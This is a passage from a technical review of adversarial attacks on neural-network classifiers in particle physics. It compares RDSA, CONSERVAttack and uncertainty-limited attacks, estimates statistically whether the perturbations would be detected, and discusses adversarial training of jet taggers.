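The constraints are also stricter than necessary because they apply to each background jet separately, while an experiment can check only distributions. Suppose half the jets with a mass of 80 GeV moved to 85 GeV and an equal number moved from 85 to 80 GeV. The mass histogram would stay the same, but $L_{\mathrm{bg}}$ would penalise every change. Nachman and Shimmin suggest constraining large batches or the whole dataset instead of single jets.

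In another respect the constraints are too loose, because they cover the mass, the momentum and the classifier's score but not $D_2$ or the correlations between quantities. Analysts who checked more histograms might have noticed the perturbation. A convincing version of this test would include every comparison that the analysts plan to make.

### Constraints in the control region only

Bechtle and colleagues later tried a different way of hiding a perturbation. Their attack, CONSERVAttack, keeps the histograms and linear correlations of the whole sample nearly unchanged. In one variant, they applied these constraints only to the control region and let the attack change all other events without restriction.

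They tested this variant on a network that separates simulated Higgs bosons from background using 30 inputs. To define the regions, they searched all inputs for the single threshold that best separated the two classes, and chose one on the estimated mass of the decaying particle. Events below the threshold formed the control region, which contained mostly background, and the rest formed the signal region.

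Over ten runs of the variant, the fooling ratio (the share of events whose predicted class changes) was close to 1 in the signal region, lower in the control region, and almost 0.8 for all events together. The main version of CONSERVAttack, which constrains the whole sample, reached 0.89 on average. The variant can be less successful despite its extra freedom because its control region has to match by itself. In the main version, a change to the histograms in the control region can cancel against an opposite change in the signal region. The control region also has fewer events than the whole sample, so each perturbation has a larger effect on its histograms.

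It is less clear that the perturbation would stay hidden. Bechtle and colleagues measured changes to the histograms with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical histograms. The distance was about 0.05 in the control region, compared with less than 0.02 in nearly all runs of the main version. A distance of 0.05 means the contents of a bin typically differ by more than 10%. The correlation matrix changed by about 9%. They expect such a sample to pass the standard checks, which is reasonable if analysts tolerate disagreements of 10–20%, as they do for tagging inputs, or if the control region is small. But the statistical uncertainty of a bin with 1,000 events is only about 3%, so a large control region would reveal the difference.

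The result for the signal region is not informative about the classifier, because an unlimited perturbation can turn a signal event into an exact copy of a background event. Even a perfect classifier would then change its output. The overall figure of 0.8 therefore depends partly on how many events are in the signal region.

### How much freedom the signal region should have

The opposite extreme is to assume that the simulation makes the same errors in both regions. In *Mind the Gap*, Algren, Golling and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption for corrections to jet simulation. They propose learning a mapping from simulation to real data in a calibration region and applying it in the signal region. The mapping can depend on a few conditioning variables, typically the jet's momentum and direction. If these variables capture all of the mismodelling, the corrected simulation matches the real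 data in the signal region too. Algren and colleagues tested the calibration only on simulated jets, with a modified simulation in place of real data.

This condition fails in the example with overlapping showers. Two jets can have the same momentum and direction but differ in the distance between the shower cores within each jet, and the error depends on that distance. A mapping learned from ordinary jets would leave part of the error in Z-boson jets uncorrected. An attack on the signal region should cover this part.

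Many mappings of the simulation are usually consistent with the control data. *Transport away your problems* (2021) recommends the one that changes the simulation least, because the simulation contains years of accumulated knowledge. A worst-case attack selects the most harmful one. The real error could be anywhere between them, and Nachman and Shimmin stress that their method does not show how likely a particular mismodelling is.

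The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on this freedom. With the uncertainty limits and histogram penalties described in the previous section, Flek and colleagues found that signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection fell by only one to two percentage points in three tasks. This result is not directly comparable with the 25% loss that Nachman and Shimmin found, because the tasks and classifiers differ, but losses of these sizes would lead to very different decisions about an analysis.

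A reasonable compromise is to split the perturbation into a shared part and an extra part:

$$\delta(x)=\delta_{\mathrm{shared}}(x)+w(x)\,\delta_{\mathrm{extra}}(x).$$

The shared part of the perturbation applies everywhere, so the control region limits it. The weight $w$ is 0 well inside the control region and rises smoothly to 1 in the signal region. A sudden jump at the boundary would be unrealistic, because analysts choose the boundary and the detector responds almost identically to events on both sides. The variant of CONSERVAttack has such a jump, since its constraints end at the mass threshold.

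Analysts should base the size of the extra part on evidence about how errors change between the regions. They can compare several simulators in both regions and measure how much their differences grow. Suppose the control region limits a shift in jet mass to 0.5%, and two simulators that agree there differ by 2% in the signal region. The extra part could then shift the mass by up to 2%, for a total of 2.5%. If the simulators share an approximation, this limit may be too small, so it is worth repeating the attack with the limit doubled to see how quickly the loss grows.

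Real data from validation regions can narrow the range further. Many analyses have these regions, which lie between the control and signal regions and contain too little signal to spoil the search. Adding their histograms to the constraints limits the perturbation close to where the classifier will be used. The attack also has to reassign each event to a region after perturbing it. Otherwise it could move events from the signal region into the control region without penalty, even though they would show up there in a real measurement.

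## Keeping distributions and correlations unchanged across the sample

An attack can change individual events a great deal and still pass control-region checks if the changes cancel across the sample. A group in Bonn and Aachen has published three attacks that exploit this. The attacks' fooling ratios range from about 2% to 89%, mainly because they differ in how much they allow a single event to change.

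### Shuffling values within their histograms

The simplest of the three is the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA), which Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*. It uses the classifier's predictions but not its gradients:

1. Make a finely binned histogram of each input over the whole dataset.
2. For each event, pick a fixed number of inputs at random.
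3. Replace each of these inputs with a value drawn from its histogram, using the bin contents as probabilities.
4. Run the classifier. If it now predicts the wrong class, keep the event. Otherwise repeat step 3, up to 100 times.

RDSA draws new values from the original histograms, so the marginal distributions hardly change. But it draws each value independently, which removes the correlations between the shuffled inputs.

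Correlations can nearly vanish in the whole sample while remaining strong in each class, as the two-variable example from the first section shows. The classifier there tags a jet as bottom if $x_1x_2$ is positive. If we redraw both inputs of a correctly tagged bottom jet, the product is negative half the time, so RDSA almost always succeeds within a few tries. Both histograms stay Gaussian. But because RDSA stops only when the product is negative, the correlation among the flipped bottom jets is $-2/\pi\approx-0.64$. Among the flipped light jets it is +0.64. If the original sample had equal numbers of both flavours, the correlation among all flipped jets is only −0.09.

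Flek and colleagues tested RDSA on six tasks. Two came from particle physics and used simulated CMS open data. In one, a network used eight inputs to recognise Higgs bosons that decay invisibly. In the other, a network used 87 momenta and angles of the particles in a jet to distinguish jets in top-quark pair events from jets in W-boson pair events. The other four tasks were forecasting rain in Australia, reading handwritten digits, recognising human activities from smartphone sensors and predicting deaths in intensive care. On all six, the fooling ratio rose with the number of shuffled inputs.

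RDSA barely changed the histograms of the physics inputs. LowProFool, a gradient-based attack for tabular data, typically changed the histograms two to ten times as much, measured by the Jensen-Shannon distance explained below. Saala's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics* compared RDSA with PGD, a multi-step search, on the top-versus-W network. A chi-squared test of the histograms gave a p-value of 0 for PGD at every attack size.

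A high fooling ratio under RDSA is weak evidence that a classifier is fragile. If each redraw has a 3% chance of changing the predicted class, at least one of 100 independent redraws will change it 95% of the time. When RDSA redraws all 87 inputs, only the label remains from the original jet, so even a perfect classifier would change its answer. A routine check of the correlation matrix would also show that the redrawn inputs have lost their correlations.

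RDSA is more useful as a source of training and test examples. The organisers of a 2025 machine-learning competition used it to generate test events for the top-versus-W task. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning network, which classified 88% of nominal events correctly but only about 72% of shuffled ones.

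### Measuring changes to histograms and correlations

An attack that preserves both histograms and correlations needs a number for each. Bechtle and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance for histograms. Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the fractions of nominal and perturbed events in bin $b$, and let $m_b$ be their average. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_b p_b\log\frac{p_b}{m_b}+\frac12\sum_b q_b\log\frac{q_b}{m_b}}.$$

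For similar histograms, this is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}\approx\sqrt{\frac18\sum_b\frac{(p_b-q_b)^2}{m_b}}.$$

If every bin changes by a fraction $r$, the distance is about $0.35\,r$. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to a change of about 6% per bin, and 0.045 to about 13%.

For correlations, they compare the correlation matrices before and after the attack:

$$\Delta_F=\frac{\lVert C_{\mathrm{adv}}-C_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert_F}{\lVert C_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert_F}.$$

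The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the two-variable example, changing the correlation for bottom jets from +0.5 to −0.5 gives $\Delta_F=1.41/1.58=0.89$.

With more inputs, very different changes can give the same $\Delta_F$. The correlation matrix of 30 uncorrelated inputs has a norm of $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, all of it from the 1s on the diagonal. A $\Delta_F$ of 0.2 could then mean that all 435 correlations changed by 0.04, or that one changed by 0.77 and the rest stayed the same. Physicists would notice the second case immediately, so the largest change in any single correlation is worth reporting too.

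### CONSERVAttack: choosing the least visible change

CONSERVAttack, whose control-region variant appeared in the previous section, uses the gradient only to decide whether an input should go up or down. The two measures above determine how far it goes:

1. Compute the loss gradient for each event and keep only its signs.
2. For each input, list candidate shifts in the direction that raises the loss. The list starts at a minimum shift and continues in equal steps.
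3. For each candidate, calculate $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and $\Delta_F$ for the whole sample as if that one value had changed.
4. Apply the candidate with the smallest $\alpha D_{\mathrm{JS}}+\beta\Delta_F$. Skip the input if every candidate exceeds the limits on either measure.
5. Repeat for ten rounds. By default, leave an event alone once the classifier gets it wrong, but keep counting it in the histograms and correlations.

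The cost in step 4 does not include the classifier's loss, but the attack still causes misclassifications because every candidate moves in the direction that initially raises the loss. Among these candidates, the attack tends to select shifts that correct distortions that earlier shifts introduced. For example, if earlier shifts have left one bin too empty and another too full, moving a value from the full bin to the empty one lowers $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$.

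Changing one value affects only two bins of one histogram, along with that input's mean, its variance and its correlations with the other inputs. Bechtle and colleagues update these numbers exactly, because recomputing every histogram and correlation for each candidate would be far too slow. With these updates, the work per candidate does not grow with the number of events.

They attacked ten separately trained networks on each of two tasks. The first is the Higgs task from the previous section, with 30 inputs. The second is the top-versus-W jet task, with the same 87 inputs as in the RDSA study.

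| | Higgs against background | Top against W jets |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shift | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Step between candidates | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ | 4, 1 | 6.5, 1 |
| Histogram bins | 200 | 200 |
| Average fooling ratio | 0.89 | 0.675 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over inputs | Below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | 0.045 on average |
| Change in correlations, $\Delta_F$ | Below 0.2 | 0.182 on average |

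On the top-versus-W task, the attack fooled the network less often but changed the histograms more. The limits in step 4 apply to each change separately, not to the final result. The distance limit for this task was 0.003, but many small changes added up to fifteen times that limit.

Individual events can be unrealistic even when these two measures are preserved. CONSERVAttack has no limit based on measurement uncertainty, so a value can change a lot if another event changes to compensate. The Higgs inputs include 13 quantities derived from the other 17, such as the angular distance between the tau lepton and the other lepton. The published procedure does not recompute the derived quantities, so they can contradict the other inputs, as in the earlier example with displacement significances. One input, the number of jets, is a count and so should be a whole number.

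### A ring around a cluster

Bechtle and colleagues illustrate the attack with two variables. Signal events form a round Gaussian cluster at the origin. Background events form a ring around it, with a Gaussian spread in radius and a uniform distribution in angle. Neither class has a linear correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but a classifier can easily separate the classes by distance from the origin.

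In principle, an attack could move background events into the centre without changing either histogram. For example, two background events on a ring of radius $r$ might lie at $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. If they exchange their $x_1$ values, the first moves to $(0,0)$, where the classifier will label it as signal, and the second moves to $(r,r)$. Both histograms still contain the same values. Repeating the exchange with mirrored pairs, such as $(-r,0)$ and $(0,r)$, also keeps the linear correlation at zero. But a scatter plot would show events in the corners, outside the ring, where no background should be.

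CONSERVAttack cannot make this exchange because moving an event outwards from the ring would lower the loss. It moves all the background events inwards, and in this test the signal events stayed where they were, so no outward movement offset the shift. The histograms changed noticeably, although they kept their central dip and two peaks. The fooling ratio was only 0.354.

Many of the events that moved into the centre came from near the coordinate axes. Moving an event from $(r,0)$ to the centre changes one value, while moving one from the diagonal changes both. With 30 or 87 inputs, an attack has many more ways to spread the change. It can also perturb both classes, so that signal events fill the gaps that background events leave.

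### Preserving nonlinear dependence

The ring also shows that two variables can depend on each other without being linearly correlated. Bechtle and colleagues therefore tested a version of CONSERVAttack that preserves distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent. To calculate it, we make a table for each variable of the distances between all pairs of events, subtract the row and column averages, and measure how closely the two tables agree.

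Using distance correlation takes much longer because every candidate requires a new comparison of all pairs of events. With 30 inputs and 1,000 events, each candidate takes on the order of $30^2\times1{,}000^2$, or 900 million, operations, compared with about 30 to update the linear correlations. Bechtle and colleagues were therefore limited to 2,500 perturbed events for training and 1,000 for testing. When they repeated the linear version with equally small samples, they found that the fooling ratio was substantially lower with distance correlation.

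Both versions did worse than the full-sized attack because each event has more influence on the histograms of a small sample. Even distance correlation would miss the three-variable error from the first section when applied to pairs of inputs.

### Adding limits from measurement uncertainty

The third attack, from the 2026 paper on hidden systematics by Flek and colleagues, limits individual values as well as the sample. With $z_i=\delta_i/\sigma_i$ for a shift in units of its uncertainty, it maximises

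$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda_{\chi^2}\,\chi^2(x,x+\delta)-\lambda_\Delta\,\langle z_i^2\rangle.$$

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy. The second penalises differences between the nominal and perturbed histograms. Ordinary histograms change in jumps when a value crosses a bin edge, which leaves them without a useful gradient, so Flek and colleagues use a smooth version. The third term is the average squared shift over all inputs and events in a batch, which Flek and colleagues describe as a Gaussian prior on the perturbations. Both penalties have a weight of 0.5 in the top-versus-W and quark-gluon tests.

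The attack uses the version of PGD described earlier, in which steps shrink as a value moves away from its starting point. After each step, it clips every value to within three uncertainties, which is 6% for momenta in these two tests.

The fooling ratio was 2–3% on all three tasks: telling top-quark pair events from W pair events, telling quark jets from gluon jets, and deciding whether an event's missing transverse energy exceeds 60 GeV. Missing transverse energy measures the momentum carried away by particles that leave no signal, such as neutrinos.

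| Task | Network | Simulated sample | AUC, nominal | AUC, perturbed | Loss of signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pairs against W pairs | Fully connected, about 7,000 parameters | 100,000 events | 0.842 | 0.815 | 2.0 ± 0.5 points |
| Quark against gluon jets | Graph network, about 100,000 parameters | 50,000 jets | 0.704 | 0.692 | 1.3 ± 0.3 points |
| Missing transverse energy | Transformer, about 400,000 parameters | 150,000 events | 0.668 | 0.658 | 1.1 ± 0.4 points |

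The efficiency losses are measured at a fixed background rejection. Most of the events that changed class had been close to the classifier's threshold, as expected from such small shifts.

The smallest network lost the most. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few strong inputs, while the larger networks use information from many tracks. This is plausible, but the three networks also differ in their tasks, inputs and assumed uncertainties. Training networks of several sizes on one task would test the explanation better.

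They also found that simple selections with fixed thresholds were hardly affected. This comparison favours the simple selections because the attack followed the gradients of the neural networks. One of the selections requires the leading jet to have more than 60 GeV of transverse momentum. An attack designed for this selection could remove an event by lowering the jet's transverse momentum from 63 to 59.5 GeV, a change of less than 6%.

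### Two formulas that need care

Flek and colleagues write that the average of $z_i^2$ penalises shared, one-sided shifts. But for any input, this average equals the square of the mean shift plus the variance of the shifts:

$$\langle z_i^2\rangle=\langle z_i\rangle^2+\mathrm{Var}(z_i).$$

The penalty is 0.25 whether every event shifts by +0.5 uncertainties or half shift by +0.5 and half by −0.5. The term therefore limits the size of the shifts but does not favour symmetric ones.

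The histogram penalty can prevent a shared shift only if it covers enough events. Suppose all jet momenta rise by half an uncertainty, or 1%, and their standard deviation is 50% of the mean. The average then moves by 0.02 standard deviations. This is about six standard errors in a sample of 100,000 events but less than half a standard error in a batch of 500. A penalty computed separately for each batch might therefore never detect the shift.

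Flek and colleagues report that the shifts in their samples were roughly symmetric, so the problem may not have affected their results. Anyone who reuses the formula should add a separate penalty on $\langle z_i\rangle^2$ for each input, starting only where the shared shift exceeds the calibration uncertainty.

The second formula belongs to their variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It adds a margin term that the attack tries to minimise:

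$$f=\max\big(\kappa-s\,Z(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the logit, which is positive when the classifier favours signal, and $\kappa$ is the desired margin. The paper defines $s$ as +1 for signal and −1 for background, which works only if these refer to the attack's target class.

For a signal event with $Z=2$ and $\kappa=1$, setting $s$ by the true class gives $s=+1$ and $f=0$, so $f$ does not push the event towards misclassification. For a misclassified signal event with $Z=-0.5$, the same sign would push the event towards the correct answer. If the target class sets $s$ instead, then $s=-1$, and $f$ is 3 for the first event and reaches 0 once $Z$ has fallen to −1. The variant lowered signal efficiency by 2.8 ± 0.5 points on the top-versus-W task, so the code probably uses the correct sign.

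### Can a second classifier find the perturbed events?

To look for changes that involve many inputs at once, Flek and colleagues trained a second classifier, with the same design as the one under attack, to tell perturbed events from nominal ones. If the two samples are indistinguishable, the second classifier's AUC should be 0.5. For top-pair events it was 0.495 ± 0.002, and they report values close to 0.5 in all cases.

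This result is hard to reconcile with the damage to the original classifier. If an attack lowers the scores of signal events, those scores carry some information about which events were perturbed. We can estimate how much by assuming that the scores follow Gaussians of equal width and that the attack shifts the two classes toward each other by equal amounts. The drop in AUC from 0.842 to 0.815 then corresponds to a shift of about 0.075 standard deviations in each class, and the original network's score alone would separate nominal from perturbed signal events with an AUC of about 0.52.

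A second classifier with the same design could in principle learn this score and do at least as well. Its AUC of 0.495 therefore suggests that it failed to learn a weak difference during training. Running the original classifier's score through the same test would be an easy check.

The perturbation could still be hard to find in real data, where events have no labels and physicists see signal and background together. The attack pushes signal and background scores in opposite directions, so most of the change cancels in the combined sample. It would not cancel in a control region that consists almost entirely of one class.

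CONSERVAttack is easier to detect in this way. Bechtle and colleagues trained a network that recognised most of the Higgs events that the attack had perturbed. A later section covers this kind of detection as a possible defence.

### Why one attack fools 89% of events and another 3%

The fooling ratios of the three attacks are not directly comparable:

| | RDSA | CONSERVAttack | Attack with uncertainty limits |
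|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single value | Range of the input's histogram | No uncertainty limit | Three uncertainties |
| Histograms of the sample | Approximately preserved | Penalty and limit per change | Penalty |
| Correlations of the sample | Removed | Penalty and limit per change | No direct constraint, but small shifts preserve them |
| Events counted in the fooling ratio | Correctly classified ones | All | All |
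| Fooling ratio | Rises with the number of shuffled inputs | 0.89 and 0.675 | 0.02–0.03 |

The definition of the fooling ratio explains little of the gap. If a classifier is right 76% of the time and an attack changes 3% of all predictions, all of them initially correct, the fooling ratio among correctly classified events is $3\%/0.76\approx4\%$.

By default, CONSERVAttack does not change events that the classifier already gets wrong, so the ratio as defined, over all events, cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. A value of 0.89 would therefore require either a network that classified at least 89% of events correctly or a ratio that in practice counted only correctly classified events.

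The choice of task also does not mainly explain the gap in fooling ratios. Both studies include a classifier that separates top-quark pairs from W pairs, and the fooling ratio on this task was 0.675 in one study and 0.02–0.03 in the other. The inputs do differ, since CONSERVAttack could change 87 particle-level values, while the attack with uncertainty limits could change 12 event-level values.

Very small changes can fool a network with 87 particle-level inputs. In another task of the 2025 competition, entrants attacked a similar top-versus-W network without having to preserve any distributions. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning attack, which raises the loss until the prediction flips and then shrinks the change as far as possible. For difficult events, it starts the search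 from a mixture of the event and one from the other class. The attack flipped the predictions for all 5,000 test events, and the absolute shifts of the 87 inputs added up to about 0.0012 on average, in the units the network used.

This result suggests that the constraints on the sample limited CONSERVAttack on the jet task, although the two studies used different networks and search methods. It also shows that a small shift in the network's units may be enough to change a prediction, but not whether such a shift is small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

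The most important difference is the limit on individual values. Without it, even a perfect classifier can fail when the distributions of the whole sample are preserved. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of signal and background events, and we swap all the input values of each signal event with those of a background event. Every histogram and correlation stays the same, including those that involve many inputs. Yet a perfect classifier now gets every event wrong, because the swap is equivalent to switching the labels.

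CONSERVAttack does not perform this exchange, but its constraints would allow the result because they apply to the whole test set, which mixes both classes. Constraining the histograms and correlations of each class separately would exclude such exchanges. This would be a strict requirement, since experiments can rarely check each class separately in real data, but it would show how much of the fooling ratio depends on moving events between classes.

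With uncertainty limits, a background event cannot turn into a typical signal event. Only events already near the decision boundary can cross it. If an allowed perturbation changes the logit by at most 0.3, no event with a logit above 0.3 or below −0.3 can change class.

The 2–3% may also underestimate what the limits permit. The search on the first two tasks took 20 steps of at most 0.04. If these steps are in units of the uncertainty, a value could move by at most 0.8 uncertainties, well below the limit of three. If they are in units of each input's spread across events, they are large enough to reach that limit. Running the search with more and larger steps would show whether the 2–3% is an underestimate.

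The high ratios show that checks of histograms and linear correlations can miss almost any classification error, but not that a simulator would make such errors. The low ratios apply if the assumed detector uncertainties are right and cover the main errors, and they do not account for errors in the parton shower. A direct comparison would run both attacks on the same network and add the uncertainty limits to CONSERVAttack one at a time. A later section explains how to turn any of these ratios into an uncertainty on a measurement.

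### When statistics hide a change

Whether a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.02 is small depends on the number of events. The published distances compare the same events before and after an attack. In an experiment, the real and simulated samples contain different events, so their histograms differ by chance even if the simulation is perfect. A perturbation is hidden if its effect is small compared with these chance differences.

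The following calculation is the author's own. Take two independent samples of $N$ events from the same distribution, sorted into $k$ bins. If a bin has probability $m_b$, the difference between the two observed fractions has a variance of $2m_b(1-m_b)/N$. Inserting this into the approximate formula for $D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2$ gives

$$\frac18\sum_b\frac{2m_b(1-m_b)}{Nm_b}=\frac{k-1}{4N},$$

so the typical distance is

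$$D_{\mathrm{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{4N}}.$$

With 50 bins, the chance difference is 0.035 for 10,000 events and 0.011 for 100,000. A perturbation with a distance of 0.02 is therefore smaller than the chance difference at 10,000 events but nearly twice as large at 100,000.

A chi-squared test makes the comparison more precise. For two equally large samples, the test value is about $4N D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2$. With 50 bins it averages 49 if the simulation is perfect, and it exceeds 66.3 in 5% of cases. A perturbation adds $4N$ times its own squared distance:

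| Events per sample | Chance distance | Average test value with a perturbation of 0.02 | Probability that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 51 | About 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 65 | A little over 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 209 | Almost 100% |

At 10,000 events, the perturbation therefore passes slightly more than half the time. Experiments often simulate many more events than they record, in which case the chance distance comes from the real data alone and falls to $\sqrt{(k-1)/(8N)}$, or 0.025 for 10,000 real events. The probability of detection then rises above 80%.

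Analysts also look at more than one histogram. If each of 30 independent inputs had a distance of 0.02, the combined test value for 10,000 events would be 1,950 instead of 1,470. The expected spread is about 54, so the perturbation would be obvious. Correlations between inputs weaken this test, but combining all the histograms still reveals changes that no single histogram shows.

When there are many bins, comparing a perturbation with the chance distance is only a rough guide to whether a test would detect it. With 200 bins, as in the main CONSERVAttack tests, the chance distance for 100,000 events is 0.022, slightly more than the perturbation's 0.02. A chi-squared test would still detect the perturbation easily, because the test value would rise from 199 to 359, an increase of about eight standard deviations.

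The same reasoning applies to correlations. If $d$ inputs are uncorrelated, chance differences between two samples give

$$\Delta_F\approx\sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)}{N}}.$$

For 87 inputs, sampling noise alone gives a $\Delta_F$ of 0.13 with 10,000 events and 0.04 with 100,000. The average $\Delta_F$ of 0.182 on the top-versus-W task would correspond to a typical change of 0.02 in each correlation. Two samples of 10,000 events typically differ by 0.014 per correlation, so no single entry of the matrix would stand out, but a sum over all 3,741 pairs would reveal the change.

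RDSA redraws values at random, so its histograms would differ slightly from the originals even if it did not select misclassified events. With 50 bins and 50,000 events, the expected distance between the histograms from chance alone is 0.011, similar to the roughly 0.01 that Flek and colleagues report for their physics tasks.

Analysts can use these formulas to set the limit before they run an attack. For 50 bins and two equally large samples, a test at the 5% level detects a perturbation about half the time when its distance is

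$$D\approx\frac{2.1}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is 0.03 for a control region with 5,000 events and 0.002 for one with a million. An attack meant to stay hidden in the larger region should therefore have a limit about 14 times tighter, which it should meet both at each step of the search and at the end.

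## Training the classifier on perturbed simulation

An attack finds events on which a classifier fails. To make the classifier less sensitive, we have to train it on those events. Published training methods differ in how many events they perturb and which version of the classifier they attack. Some worked with almost no loss of accuracy, but at least one ruined the classifier.

### The training loop

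Ordinary training takes a batch of simulated events, computes the loss and adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower it. Adversarial training inserts a search before each adjustment:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of nominal events x with labels y:
        keep θ fixed and search for a perturbation δ in Δ(x)
        keep x + δ fixed and compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) in θ
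        θ ← θ − η · gradient
```

An epoch is one pass through the training sample, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

The last two steps treat $\delta$ as a constant, although the search would have found a different $\delta$ for a different $\theta$. This still gives the correct gradient of the maximum loss if the search finds the true maximum, because a small change in $\delta$ then has no first-order effect on the loss (the envelope theorem). With an approximate search such as FGSM, the gradient is not guaranteed to be correct.

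The search for perturbations has to run again for every batch because the classifier's weights keep changing. A perturbation that caused a misclassification in the last epoch may no longer cause one.

### Three choices of loss and schedule

The simplest choice is to train on perturbed inputs only, as in the loop above. Stein and colleagues did this with jets perturbed by FGSM.

De Moor instead alternates between nominal and perturbed training. Half the steps use the ordinary cross-entropy on nominal jets. The other half use

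$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the perturbed jet. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero if they agree and grows as they move apart. It ties the two predictions together without using the label.

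De Moor tried many values of $\lambda$ and found that it had little effect on training until it reached about 50, where the network no longer converged. The final value was 1. The three-input example suggests why $\lambda$ mattered so little. There, an FGSM step of 0.1 lowered the bottom probability from 0.731 to 0.668. The cross-entropy on the perturbed jet is 0.404, but the divergence between the two predictions is only 0.009. The tying term is therefore a small correction at $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=50$ it is 0.47, which is larger than the cross-entropy.

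CONSERVAttack needs a different schedule because it controls the histograms and correlations of a whole sample. It would make little sense to run it separately on each small batch. Bechtle and colleagues therefore generate perturbed events in rounds and store them:

```
train a classifier f0 on the nominal training set D
T ← D
for each round:
    draw new attack settings at random
    attack f0 on the events in D
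    add the perturbed events to T, with their correct labels
    train a classifier on T and save it
```

They used ten rounds for the Higgs task and five for the top-versus-W task. In each round of the Higgs task, they drew the following settings from fixed ranges: the minimum shift, the step between candidates (0.005 to 0.03), the two weights in the cost function, and the limits on each change.

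Every round attacks the first classifier, $f_0$. The retrained classifiers could develop new weaknesses that none of the stored events cover, so this schedule does not solve the min-max problem, even approximately. But we can inspect the stored events before training on them. We could also generate all the rounds first and train only once, since the attack never uses the later classifiers.

| | Perturbed inputs only | Alternating steps with a tying term | Growing training set |
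|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal events in training | None | Half the steps | A share that shrinks with each round, to as little as 1/11 after ten |
| Classifier under attack | The current one | The current one | The first one |
| Main extra cost | One pass per search step | One pass per search step, in half the training steps, plus the tying term | One attack on the full sample per round, and a larger sample to train on |

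With a one-step search, training only on perturbed inputs takes two forward-backward passes per jet. In the alternating schedule, an unperturbed step takes one pass and a perturbed step takes two to three, depending on how much of the nominal pass the software can reuse. Half the steps are perturbed, so the average is 1.5 to 2 passes. De Moor chose this share to fit the available computing time and recommends optimising it, or perturbing every step, if time allows.

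### A flavour tagger trained on FGSM jets

In *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, Stein and colleagues used about 11.5 million jets from a simulated ATLAS-like detector, with 72% for training, 8% for validation and 20% for testing. The 184 inputs describe the jet, its secondary vertices and the six tracks with the most significant displacement. The network has five hidden layers of 100 nodes each and outputs the probabilities that a jet is bottom, charm or light.

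Light jets made up 48.7% of the sample, bottom jets 39.3% and charm jets only 12.0%. Stein and colleagues weighted the jets so that the three flavours counted equally and had the same distributions of momentum and direction. The network still tended to choose the most frequent class, so they replaced the cross-entropy with the focal loss,

$$L=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability for the true flavour. They set $\gamma$ to 25, which is a very strong choice. A jet with $p=0.1$ has a loss of 0.17, and a jet with $p=0.5$ has a loss of about $2\times10^{-8}$. The weights therefore respond almost entirely to jets that the tagger gets badly wrong. The attack still moves all jets equally far, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient.

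The tests used attack sizes of up to 0.05 with the 25% cap, while training used 0.01 with no cap. At 0.05, even with the cap, the test shift is larger than the training shift for every value more than 0.04 standard deviations from zero, so the tagger was tested on larger changes than it was trained on.

For the nominally trained classifier, the attack of size 0.05 that lowered the AUC for bottom against light jets to 0.883 also reduced the bottom efficiency from 73% to 60%, at a threshold that lets 1% of light jets pass. A real mismodelling with the same effect on efficiency would give a scale factor of 0.82.

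Adversarial training cost almost nothing on nominal jets and removed more than half of the damage to charm tagging:

| | Nominal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light, AUC on nominal jets | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Charm against light, AUC on nominal jets | 0.759 | 0.757 |
| Charm against light, loss of performance under attack | 21% | 8.2% |

If the percentages are relative changes in AUC, the attack lowers the nominal tagger's AUC to about 0.60 and the adversarially trained tagger's to about 0.69. Stein and colleagues attacked each tagger using its own gradients, so the adversarially trained tagger did not benefit from facing perturbations designed for the nominal one.

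They also repeated the test after every epoch. As training went on, the nominal tagger improved on nominal jets but got worse on perturbed ones. This trade-off was much weaker with adversarial training. The adversarially trained tagger regained some robustness until its nominal AUC reached about 0.938, then slowly lost it. A team willing to give up 0.008 in AUC could stop training there. It makes sense to save the network after each epoch and choose a version using both nominal and perturbed validation jets.

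A test with FGSM favours a tagger trained on FGSM. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training: exploring the loss surface*, a 2023 follow-up by Stein, therefore also cites comparisons using distortions that do not depend on the network. Some of these shifted all inputs up or all inputs down, and others added random Gaussian noise. The adversarially trained tagger did better in each case. This is better evidence than the FGSM test, although real mismodelling is unlikely to look like any of these distortions.

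### Why training flattens the loss

For a logistic classifier, we can calculate what training on FGSM events does. Let $m$ be the margin, which is $z$ for a bottom jet and $-z$ for a light jet, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An FGSM step lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where the $w_i$ are the weights. The training loss becomes

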